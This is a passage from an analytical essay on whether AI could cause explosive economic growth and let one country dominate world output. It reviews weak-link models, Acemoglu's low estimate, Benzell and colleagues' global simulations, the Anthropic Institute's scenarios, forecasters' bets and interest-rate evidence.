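The speed of automation, in the top row, is the only factor that affects just when growth could take off. If robots take 40 years to spread instead of ten, growth can still take off once they have spread.

The assumption about spending is more serious. GDP growth is roughly the average growth in output of different products, weighted by spending on each. Suppose output of machine-made products grows by 30 percent a year and output of everything else by 1 percent. If people spend half their money on each, the economy grows by 15.5 percent. But as machine-made products become cheap, people may spend the savings on childcare, live music or a house by the sea. If machine-made products fall to a tenth of spending, the economy grows by only 3.9 percent, even though output of those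 products still grows by 30 percent.

Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* applies it to AI and concludes that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Essential tasks that are hard to improve can also prevent explosive growth when AI automates research. Even with modest growth, people could have all the manufactured goods they wanted, and Moll and Imas note that GDP may miss some of the benefit.

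Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward harms such as cyberattacks, because damage to a single link can cause large losses.

The assumption about research seems unnecessary in the long run, because growth in the capital-only model becomes explosive without new technology, as long as machines can do all the work and earn back their cost quickly. The assumption matters more for the next 10 to 15 years, when the robots still have to be invented.

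Growth of 4 to 5 percent a year would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it wouldn't bring supremacy quickly. If a country with 25 percent of world output grew at 4.5 percent for 15 years while the rest of the world grew at 3 percent, its share would rise to about 29 percent.

### Acemoglu's much lower estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, a figure cited by Jones and Tonetti. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts his estimate of the gain in GDP at under 2 percent in total over ten years.

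Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* assumes that AI could affect about 20 percent of the tasks in the economy, and that firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by about 14.4 percent, productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or roughly 0.7 percent over the decade. Acemoglu then lowers the figure somewhat, because some of the tasks will be harder for AI to learn than those in early studies.

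Acemoglu's estimate depends almost entirely on these inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of them and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his figure. Acemoglu's list of tasks also reflects what chatbots could do in 2023, and agents can now complete work that takes a person hours.

Even with an updated list, this method wouldn't estimate the effect of full automation. If AI did every task at the same 14 percent saving, the method would still show a one-off gain of only 14 percent. It measures what firms save on the work they do today and leaves out the possibility that they build millions of extra machine workers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that most economists who study AI's effects also leave out AI that improves itself, while many models in which machines can do every task show growth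 of 20 percent a year or more. Much of the gap between the low and high estimates comes from these different assumptions about what AI can do.

### Replies to the weak-link argument

Full automation removes human weak links by definition. If machines can do every task more cheaply than people, *s* is 100 percent and the formula has no upper limit. Jones and Tonetti's simulations also show explosive growth in that case. Critics therefore mostly accept the mechanism but argue that the model puts full automation too late.

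The blog Bayesian Investor argued in July 2026 that past automation is a poor guide because it was so narrow. A combine harvester only threshes grain, so each new task needed a new machine. By the blog's account, AI began to move about a decade ago from systems built for one task to systems whose learning carries over to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this shift.

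Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping an elderly patient with dementia who is confused at night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. It also expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of this disagreement to the question of when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person.

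The evidence for fast progress is much stronger for computer work than for manual work. Bayesian Investor cites experiments in which better software made existing robots more dexterous, but they are still far from being able to rewire a building. Even if good enough robots existed in 2030, factories would be making only 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by then, according to Denain and Rivière's projection for a surge in demand. Replacing most manual workers would take considerably longer, though it might be possible by 2040.

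Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030, but also claims in the same post that σ "ceases to matter" once the remaining weak links aren't human labour. The claim about σ goes too far, because if σ is low, a shortage of electricity holds back the economy just as a shortage of electricians does. Robots can build more power stations, but σ would still matter for anything that machines can't make more of, such as land.

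Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that hardly anything in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. Coey was answering an early version, in which output was only 4 percent higher by 2040, and suggests several changes:

- Research could concentrate on the weak links. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks by the same proportion, but a firm has most to gain from a breakthrough on the task that holds it back.
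- AI research could have its own feedback loop. The model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI faster than everything else.
- Digital workers could multiply as fast as firms invest in them, which would make up for the slow growth of human labour.
- AI could make research itself more productive. If so, numbers that fit the past 40 years or more may not fit the next 40.
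- Machines could make people better at the tasks they keep. In the model, a machine either takes over a task or leaves the worker's skill at it unchanged.

The point about weak links is less convincing than it looks, because firms have always wanted to automate their most expensive tasks, and that incentive already produced the rate of 1.7 percent a year. Digital workers also can't relieve a shortage of nurses or electricians until they have bodies. The two points about research are harder to answer, since a small change in how much research speeds up further research can turn slow acceleration into explosive growth. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

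The value of σ is uncertain too. According to Bayesian Investor, the latest version of Jones and Tonetti's paper lowers it from 0.3 to 0.2. If 90 percent of output became unlimited, total output would rise 1.8-fold at 0.2, 2.7-fold at 0.3 and tenfold at 0.5. All of these values come from periods in which people still did much of the work, and nobody has observed what firms do when nine tenths of tasks cost almost nothing. They might redesign their products to avoid the slow tasks, as grocers did when they replaced counter service with self-service. Customers might also do without some human services, a possibility Restrepo allows for by distinguishing bottleneck from supplementary work. Jones and Tonetti couldn't easily detect tasks that disappear, because they told ChatGPT to list only tasks that existed both 75 years ago and today.

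### Whether growth explodes, and when

Much of this dispute is about when growth would take off. Jones says that growth "could indeed explode", but slowly, and Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. The date depends on the rate of automation, the arrival of capable robots, the pace of investment and the value of σ while people still do essential work. Changing these within the range that these authors consider moves the date from the 2030s to the 2200s.

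Whether growth explodes depends on whether the economy will always need something machines can't provide. This could be a task only people can do, a service customers want only from people, or a resource nobody can make more of. We can't tell from past data whether such a bottleneck exists. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the futures with full and incomplete automation are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

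Better forecasts of AI's abilities might not bring the two sides together either. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and much less because they differ on how fast AI will improve. Moll and Imas, for example, expect highly capable AI but doubt that it would lead to rapid growth.

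A permanent weak link would also limit how far a leader could pull ahead. Suppose machines supplied unlimited amounts of everything except tasks that make up 5 percent of output, and people stayed in their old jobs. Output would rise 20-fold at σ = 0.5 but only 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. If no other country automated, a leader that started with 25 percent of world output would end up with 87 percent in the first case and 55 percent in the second. The leader could raise both figures by moving the freed workers into the remaining jobs, but its output would still reach a ceiling, and followers could then begin to close the gap.

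## The case that the leader gains a larger but limited share

Automation could shift output towards the leading country even if growth never becomes explosive. In several models of the world economy, AI makes it profitable to replace workers with machines, but at first only where wages are high. The leader's share of world output grows in these models, but other economies remain large and some later recover part of what they lost.

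### Why machines go where wages are high

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira pointed out that firms install a labour-saving machine only if it costs less than the workers it replaces.

Suppose a machine costs $200,000 and does one person's job. It loses 7 percent of its value each year, and the money spent on it could have earned 3 percent interest, so owning the machine costs 10 percent of its price, or $20,000 a year. A firm that pays each worker $50,000 a year will buy it, and so will a firm in a middle-income country that pays $25,000, but a firm in a poor country that pays $8,000 won't.

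If firms in rich countries all want such machines at once, they compete for the world's savings and push up interest rates everywhere. At 7 percent interest, the machine costs $28,000 a year. The rich country's firms still buy it, but the middle-income country's firms now keep their workers. That country's savers also send more of their money abroad, where it earns more, so less is left at home for ordinary buildings and equipment. For a while, the middle-income country can grow more slowly than if nobody had invented the machine. The delay in automating ends when its wages have risen far enough or interest rates have fallen.

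### A first simulation

*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models this mechanism in 17 regions that cover over 150 countries and 99 percent of the world's people. The simulated people work, save, raise children and retire. Each year, firms in every region choose between their old technology and a newer one that needs more capital and less labour. In the main scenario, labour's share of American income falls ten times as fast as it would on current trends, and capital's share rises from 34 percent to 60 percent by 2060.

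American output in 2050 is then 71 percent higher than it would otherwise be, but world output hardly changes. American firms adopt the new technology at once and draw in savings from other countries. People who expect to be richer later also save less now, which leaves less to invest. The return on investment rises instead of falling below 3 percent. Chinese firms find the new technology worth buying only from 2046, and growth slows in China, India and Africa.

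The size of the American gain depends on the kind of AI. If it also needs more of the best-paid 4 percent of workers, who are scarce, the gain is about half as large. If it also raises the productivity of countries that adopt it by an extra 0.7 percent a year, American output in 2100 is roughly twice as high as in the main scenario.

### The 2026 simulation

Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, run an updated version of the model with the United Nations' 2024 population forecasts. Firms combine capital with low-, middle- and high-skilled labour in a formula much like the textbook production function, and AI changes the exponents. With an exponent of 0.6 on capital, doubling capital alone raises output by 52 percent, twice as much as with the textbook exponent of one third. If the exponent rises from 0.34 to 0.6 and the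 cost of capital stays the same, firms also use about 76 percent more capital for each dollar of output, so savings flow towards the countries that adopt AI first.

The scenarios differ in how far the newest technology shifts income towards capital by 2050, after which it stops changing.

| | Current trend | Four times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of American income, 2050 | 37% | 44% | 60% |
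| Year China adopts | 2024 | 2037 | 2042 |
| American share of world output, 2050 | 14.3% | 16.8% | 26.7% |
| Chinese share of world output, 2050 | 19.2% | 18.8% | 15.6% |
| American share of world output, 2100 | 14.4% | 16.7% | 25.3% |
| Chinese share of world output, 2100 | 14.9% | 16.0% | 16.9% |

In the fastest scenario that Benzell and colleagues simulate, "Transformative AI", workers still earn 40 percent of American income. They conclude that this scenario would restore American "economic hegemony". The United States would produce one and a half times as much as China, which is also the ratio between the two economies today at market exchange rates. But the simulation gives the United States 16.4 percent of world output in 2017, close to its share at purchasing power parity, so the 25.3 percent it reaches in this scenario would be a large gain. By the historical estimates that Benzell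 and colleagues cite, the American share was 27.3 percent in 1950, 21 percent when the Berlin Wall fell and 15 percent in 2024.

In the fastest scenario, the United States and Japan adopt the new technology immediately, Western Europe in 2022, Russia in 2034 and China in 2042. India, Brazil, the Middle East and most of Africa don't adopt it this century. The simulated acceleration begins in 2018, so the intervals between these dates matter more than the dates. China adopts the technology 24 years after the United States, mainly because its wages start at about a fifth of the American level. China's output in 2050 is 17 percent lower than it would be on the current trend, but by 2100 it is 39 percent higher.

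The early American gain comes largely at other countries' expense. In 2050, American output is $41.5 trillion higher than on the current trend, and the combined output of all other countries is about $35 trillion lower. The world interest rate is 7.4 percent, compared with 2.8 percent on the current trend. By 2100 the world has built up more capital, and its output is 23 percent higher than it would otherwise be.

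The American share stops rising because the boost to growth is temporary. American output grows by about 4.7 percent a year until 2050, and then by about 2 percent, slightly slower than the world as a whole. In the fastest scenario, American output doubles relative to the rest of the world's over the century. For the United States to reach 90 percent of world output from the same starting point, that ratio would need to rise about 53-fold.

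Population matters as much as AI in these results. The 2024 forecasts show China's population falling by more than half by 2100, to about 640 million, while the United Nations' 2017 forecasts put it at just over a billion. With the older forecasts, China ends the century ahead even in the fastest AI scenario, with 29.5 percent of world output to America's 20.3 percent. On the current technological trend, ending immigration to the United States in 2025 would cut the American share of world output in 2100 from 14.4 to 9.2 percent.

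### What the simulations leave out

Full automation would push capital's share of income close to 100 percent, but the simulation caps it at 60. The cap excludes most of the effect on growth. With labour's share at 40 percent, output would grow 2.5 times as fast as productivity in the long run, compared with 1.5 times today and 20 times in the earlier case where only land is scarce. Population is also important in the results, which is another sign that people still do essential work in the simulation. In a fully automated economy, a low birth rate would do little to reduce output.

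AI doesn't speed up research in the simulation either. Productivity in each region follows a path that Benzell and colleagues set in advance, so a country can't pull ahead by automating invention, and being larger doesn't make an economy grow faster. These assumptions rule out the superexponential divergence that Davidson describes, so the results aren't evidence against it.

The simulated world also makes only one product, which people can either consume or use as capital. As a result, robots can't become cheap relative to other goods. If the $200,000 machine in the earlier example were priced at $30,000, it would cost only $4,200 a year even at 7 percent interest, and firms paying $8,000 wages would buy it too. Poor countries would then have much less reason to adopt late. With only one product, there is also no separate trade in chips, minerals or machine tools, so no country can run short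 of a part that only a rival makes.

Part of America's advantage over China is an assumption of the simulation. Chinese productivity starts at 37 percent of the American level and reaches 76 percent by 2100, a path chosen to match other economists' long-range growth forecasts. Capital flows to the more productive country, which helps the United States throughout the century. Nothing in the simulation explains why the gap should last that long. If China closed the gap sooner, for example by becoming better at building and using robots, it would attract more capital and adopt them earlier.

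The shortage of savings might also end much sooner than in the simulation, where capital takes decades to accumulate. Binder estimates that robots in a fully automated economy could double the stock of capital in a year or two.

### How poor countries could lose

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), by Alonso, Berg and colleagues at the IMF, finds a similar pattern in a simpler model. A rich country and a poor one differ only in productivity. Both use workers, ordinary capital and robots (which include AI), and technological progress makes the robots more productive.

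The rich country gains more because its high wages have already led its firms to use more robots. If robots do 20 percent of production in the rich country and 5 percent in the poor one, a 10 percent improvement in robots raises output by about 2 percent in the first and 0.5 percent in the second. Investors then move money to the rich country to buy more robots and the buildings and equipment they need. The poor country's output falls until capital becomes less scarce.

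The loss can be permanent if robots replace only unskilled workers. A poor country usually specialises in goods that unskilled workers make, such as clothing. When robots make those goods cheaper, the country has to export more of them to pay for the same imports, and investing there becomes less attractive. *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?*, a World Economic Forum article by the same economists, explains these effects and reports that firms use significantly more robots where wages are higher. The economists regard this as suggestive evidence that robots replace workers. It is consistent with their model, but high-wage countries also have more engineers and more of the industries that use robots.

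The price of a country's exports relative to its imports is called its terms of trade. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how automation can worsen them so much that a poor country becomes poorer in absolute terms. In their model, the poor country has only labour to sell, so its income rises and falls with the world wage:

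wage = (1 − *α*) × *k*^*α*

Here *k* is the world's capital per worker, *k*^*α* is output per worker, and *α* is capital's share of income. Automation raises *α*, which increases output if *k* is above 1 but leaves workers with a smaller share of it. The table shows the effect of raising *α* from one third to one half.

| Capital per worker (*k*) | Change in world output | Change in the wage |
|---|---|---|
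| 2 | +12% | −16% |
| 8 | +41% | +6% |

In the top row, the world becomes richer while the country that exports labour-intensive goods becomes poorer. In the bottom row, capital is so plentiful that the extra output more than makes up for labour's smaller share. A similar argument applies to countries that export oil or metals, if AI helps firms use less of these materials.

These are short-run effects. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people accumulate more of it, which raises wages again. If capital and labour are the only inputs, workers normally end up better off. But if land or minerals are also scarce, their owners may capture the gains and leave workers permanently worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may be among the winners, because it no longer depends mainly on cheap labour.

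Recent IMF studies also predict that rich countries will gain more, at least at first. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) finds that late adopters face higher costs of capital, and that the resulting divergence is temporary but could last a long time. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) predicts that the gap in growth will persist even if poor countries prepare better and gain more access to data and technology. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an IMF workshop in December 2025, where participants expected the United States in particular to benefit because it is home to major AI companies. They also thought robots might bring manufacturing back to rich countries, which would make it harder for poor countries to grow by exporting.

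Access to AI may not be enough to close the gap. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, argue that a country's ability to put new knowledge to productive use matters more. They estimate that countries with low levels of education and skills take about 65 years on average to leave the world's lowest-productivity group, compared with about 25 years for countries with higher levels. AI could shorten that time if it made new techniques easier to learn and adapt, or widen the gap if it mainly helped workers and firms that are already skilled.

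However, losses in the poorest countries would add little to the leader's share, because their output is so small. In the fastest scenario of the 2026 simulation, Sub-Saharan Africa's share of world output in 2100 falls from 3.9 to 2.4 percent. To become dominant, the leader would have to pull away from Europe, Japan and China, which all adopt the new technology within 24 years of the United States in that scenario.

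### Where output is produced and who owns it

A country's share of world output can differ from its share of world income, because national income counts what its residents earn, including profits from abroad.

A factory in Ohio might add $100 million a year to American GDP, paying $40 million to its workers and $60 million to its owners. If Chinese savers own half of it, they receive $30 million of the profit, so the United States has all of the output but only $70 million of the income. If machines then take over the remaining jobs, the entire $100 million goes to the owners, and each country earns $50 million. As labour's share of income falls, a country's income depends more on what its people own.

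Benzell and colleagues publish ownership figures only for the current technological trend, but these already show a large gap between where capital is used and who owns it. By 2100 in this scenario, foreigners own over half of the capital in the United States, and Chinese savers hold about a third of their wealth abroad. China's share of world output is only slightly larger than America's (14.9 percent to 14.4 percent), but its lead in national income is wider (15.6 percent to 13.6 percent). The gap could be wider in the fastest AI scenario, in which the United States needs more capital and Americans at first save less.

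The leader can also earn income from production abroad. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) raises the possibility that foreigners will receive part of the income from capital and AI in countries behind the technological frontier. A leader with a modest share of world output could therefore have a much larger share of world income, as in Davidson's example of American AI companies that profit from factories abroad.

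The location of factories may matter more for political power than who owns them. A government can tax or seize factories on its own territory, while the foreign owners may have little more than a legal claim. A rival therefore has good reason not to finance the leader's factories. China already restricts how much its residents can invest abroad.

Keeping savings at home would considerably change both countries' output. In the current-trend projection for 2100, the United States uses $647 trillion of capital, but Americans own only $297 trillion. China uses $714 trillion, and its people own $1,046 trillion. If each country could use only the capital its own people owned, and nothing else changed, the production function implies that American output would be about 25 percent lower and Chinese output about 17 percent higher.

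### Whether most users need the best AI

The Harvard economist Jason Furman doubts that having the best AI will matter much for most of the economy. He told Sweet (2026), in an interview for *Who'll win AI race?*, that the race between the United States and China has no finish line, so neither can win it. He compares AI models to cars that keep getting faster. A racing driver might need a car that can do 500 miles an hour, but 100 is plenty for everyone else. If AI develops this way, a shrinking group of users will need the best model, and the rest will manage with one far behind it.

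Furman makes exceptions for cybersecurity, military espionage and some cutting-edge research. In national security, the second-best model may not work. The location of the leading companies also affects who gets rich from owning their shares. But Furman doubts that AI companies can dominate their markets as Google and Facebook did. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but they can use a different chatbot from their friends and switch fairly easily. He also expects the United States and China to keep learning from each other's advances.

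The argument is convincing for tasks such as drafting a contract, where further improvements in the model soon stop making much difference. It is less convincing for research, because better AI could help its owner develop the next model sooner. Cutting-edge research may involve few users, but it could determine how fast the whole economy grows.

"Good enough" technology is also a bigger handicap when growth compounds. If the best robots let an economy double every 12 months and second-best robots let it double every 15, the first economy grows about 1,000-fold in ten years and the second about 250-fold. Two countries that started equal would end up with about 80 and 20 percent of their combined output. The leader's share would still be far below the 99 percent that Forethought considers possible.

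## What forecasts, markets and current data say about growth

Neither of the two countries most likely to lead in AI is growing explosively. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted all year, so output actually rose about 1.1 percent over the three months.

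Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) reports that China's third-quarter output was 4.5 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with growth of 4.3 percent in the second quarter. 中国网's *中国发布丨国家统计局* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the same release, adds that output rose 1.2 percent from the second quarter to the third, or about 4.9 percent at an annual rate. Both annual rates are far below the 20 to 30 percent that would count as explosive growth.

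Productivity isn't surging either. American output per hour of work rose by 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026), revised up from a first estimate of 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, finds that AI has had little effect on productivity so far and that most of the recent pickup came before generative AI.

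Chinese output grew by 5 percent in 2025 while employment fell by about 1.3 percent, to 725 million, according to China's statistics bureau (国家统计局's *社会事业全面发展 民生福祉取得新进步* (2026)). Output per worker therefore rose by about 6 percent. But rural employment fell by 11 million while urban employment rose by 2 million, so much of the gain probably came from people leaving low-productivity farm work, as they have for decades.

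### Building data centres versus using AI

AI can raise GDP through firms' spending on data centres and by making the people who use it more productive. So far, nearly all the visible effect comes from the spending, but only the productivity gains could lead to explosive growth.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that data centres and their equipment now cost about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of American GDP. Most of the equipment is imported, and GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported equipment, American GDP rises by $25 million.

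Furman puts the import share at 75 percent and uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but this had raised GDP by only 0.3 percent. The boom began in mid-2024, so the spending has added little more than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth. Rising share prices have also encouraged people to spend, which brings the total effect on GDP to about 0.6 percent.

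Other estimates differ mainly in how they treat imports. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software was about equal to imports of computers and chips in the third quarter, so the two roughly cancelled out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). A figure that large probably counts the spending without subtracting the imports.

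The boom has also displaced some other investment. Furman finds that private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026) reports that housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, by the first estimate. Explosive growth through robots and factories would require a large rise in total investment, not just a shift between industries.

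Furman believes that using AI is starting to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs debatable. This is good evidence that explosive growth hasn't begun, but weak evidence about whether it will, because in most models that predict explosive growth, growth stays ordinary until machines can do a large part of all work.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, estimates how AI could affect the American economy by the start of 2030 under three scenarios. It does not assign probabilities to them.

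| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income (60% today) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
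| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

A rough version of the calculation multiplies labour's share of income by the share of work done with AI and by the logarithm of the productivity gain. For the extreme scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 14 percent, close to the 13.4 percent rise in total factor productivity that the full model produces. Acemoglu's low estimate came from a similar multiplication with much smaller numbers. GDP rises by more than productivity because higher returns attract investment, which leaves the capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. If investment responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher rather than 32 percent.

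Korinek and colleagues leave advances in robotics out of their model, so AI affects only office and professional work in it. Even growth of 15 percent falls short of the usual threshold for explosive growth, and it would probably fade once AI had spread through offices, unless robots could then take over physical work. AI research also plays a very small role in the model, because experiments still depend on physical tasks. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably too low, because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

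The extreme scenario would still raise the American share of world output from 25 to about 30 percent by 2030, if the rest of the world grew by 3 percent a year.

In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", a prospect he called outlandish, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The number matches the extreme scenario, in which GDP is 49 percent above its 2024 level of about $29.3 trillion, so it is in 2024 prices. The same model without AI gives about $33 trillion.

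### What the public and forecasters expect

The Anthropic Institute also commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The questions were about when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs.

Thirty-nine percent of respondents expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it, and 49 percent thought it would cut the time at least in half.

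Korinek and colleagues fed each survey respondent's answers into their model to estimate GDP growth. For the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, the median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, and the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 10 percent. Respondents did not forecast GDP themselves, so these figures are what the public's views about AI would imply if the model were right, rather than what the public expects of the economy.

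In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, about 80 percent of each group expected the world to have changed little by the end of 2030, EconoTimes reports. That is compatible with faster growth, because a country growing at 5 percent a year might still look familiar after four years. The institute's analysts gave several reasons why growth could stay modest while AI improved: electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect measured productivity, and energy, chips and data centres could all run short.

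### Why AI insiders and economists disagree

The economist Tom Cunningham keeps a collection of forecasts of AI's effect on growth between 2025 and 2035. Moll and Imas cite it as evidence that predictions of double-digit growth are common among people who work in AI. The table compares some of the predictions they quote with economists' estimates.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, economist | AI adds less than 0.1 points a year to productivity growth over a decade |
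| Gad Levanon, economist | Growth of 3–4% a year through 2031, if there is no recession |
| Ben Moll and Alex Imas, economists | 4–5% as a reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI could push growth to 10–15% a year |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | Growth could reach 30% a year or more within the decade |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | "Economic doublings" in the 2030s |

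Moll and Imas interpret the last of these as growth of 100 percent a year. It could mean much less, since an economy that doubled three times in a decade would grow only 23 percent a year.

Moll and Imas explain the gap mainly by saying that AI insiders extrapolate from their surroundings. Programmers at an AI company can see agents transforming their own work, but software is only about 2 percent of the American economy. Moll and Imas also suspect some motivated reasoning, and think people may be too taken with the elegant mathematics of growth theory. These are reasons to discount the insiders' confidence, but they don't show that the insiders' forecasts are wrong. Economists extrapolate too, from the long record of steady growth. A growth forecast needs to draw on both insiders, who probably know more about what the next models will do, and economists, who probably know more about how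 long firms take to reorganise and build.

### A wager on 15 percent growth

Moll has bet money on the outcome. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), citing the economist Arnold Kling, reports that Moll pays $80,000 if real American GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent in one year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033, and receives $20,000 if it doesn't. MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are betting that it will happen, and Robin Hanson that it won't. Hanson's own model predicts explosive growth under full automation, so betting against it by 2033 doesn't require ruling it out later.

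Measuring from the previous peak excludes recoveries from recession. If GDP per person fell by 10 percent and then rebounded by 17 percent, it would be only about 5 percent above its old peak, and Moll would win.

At these stakes, both sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. MacAskill and Patel could therefore take the bet even if they thought such growth unlikely. But they might want a probability well above 20 percent, because the winnings would matter less to them in a world that had suddenly become so rich. The extreme scenario would narrowly win them the bet. Its growth rate of 15.4 percent is a change in logarithms, equal to an ordinary increase of about 16.6 percent, or slightly over 16 percent per person.

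### The interest-rate test

Financial markets offer another test, with far more money at stake. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and firms that expect high returns want to borrow more. Expecting a catastrophe would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money.

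The standard formula is:

*r* = *ρ* + *η* × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. *ρ* measures people's impatience, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) sets *ρ* at about 1 percent and *η* at 1. With these values, 2 percent growth gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and 30 percent growth gives a rate of 31 percent.

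However, investors are uncertain, which weakens the test considerably. Suppose they thought growth might jump from 2 to 30 percent in ten years and stay there for the next twenty. With Maresca's values, the interest rate on a 30-year bond would depend on how likely they thought the jump was.

| Chance of explosive growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
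| 50% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 21% |

A bond's payout would be worth little to people whom explosive growth had made enormously rich, so its price depends mainly on what the payout would be worth if growth stayed slow. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't see explosive growth as near-certain, but investors could still give it a 10 or 20 percent chance.

Ten-year inflation-protected American government bonds yielded around 2 percent above inflation in 2025, which is ordinary by historical standards. Any rise since then would be hard to interpret, because several things affect interest rates. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that core inflation reached 3.3 percent in October 2026 and that strong growth could give the Federal Reserve more room to raise rates. Furman points out that the data-centre boom pushes rates up by adding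 demand to an economy already at full employment. Government deficits also raise rates, while an ageing population that saves for retirement tends to lower them.

Expectations about AI could push interest rates up or down. People who feared losing their jobs might save more, which would lower rates. But in Maresca's model, wealthier households control more of the AI labour once it arrives, so everyone rushes to own capital beforehand. Bonds give no claim on that labour and have to pay more to attract buyers, so one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent. This result assumes that every household shares the timelines of AI forecasters, an assumption Maresca doubts.

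Investors seem to be more optimistic in the share market than in the bond market. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American shares since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, by Furman's figures, and their combined value has more than tripled. But investors could expect these companies to make huge profits even if the economy grew at only 4 percent.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument is also relevant to the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. In the extreme scenario, the return on capital after depreciation rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, because the model doesn't link that return to growth through the formula above. Korinek and colleagues say that adding the link could raise the return substantially.

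### Early signs of a faster path

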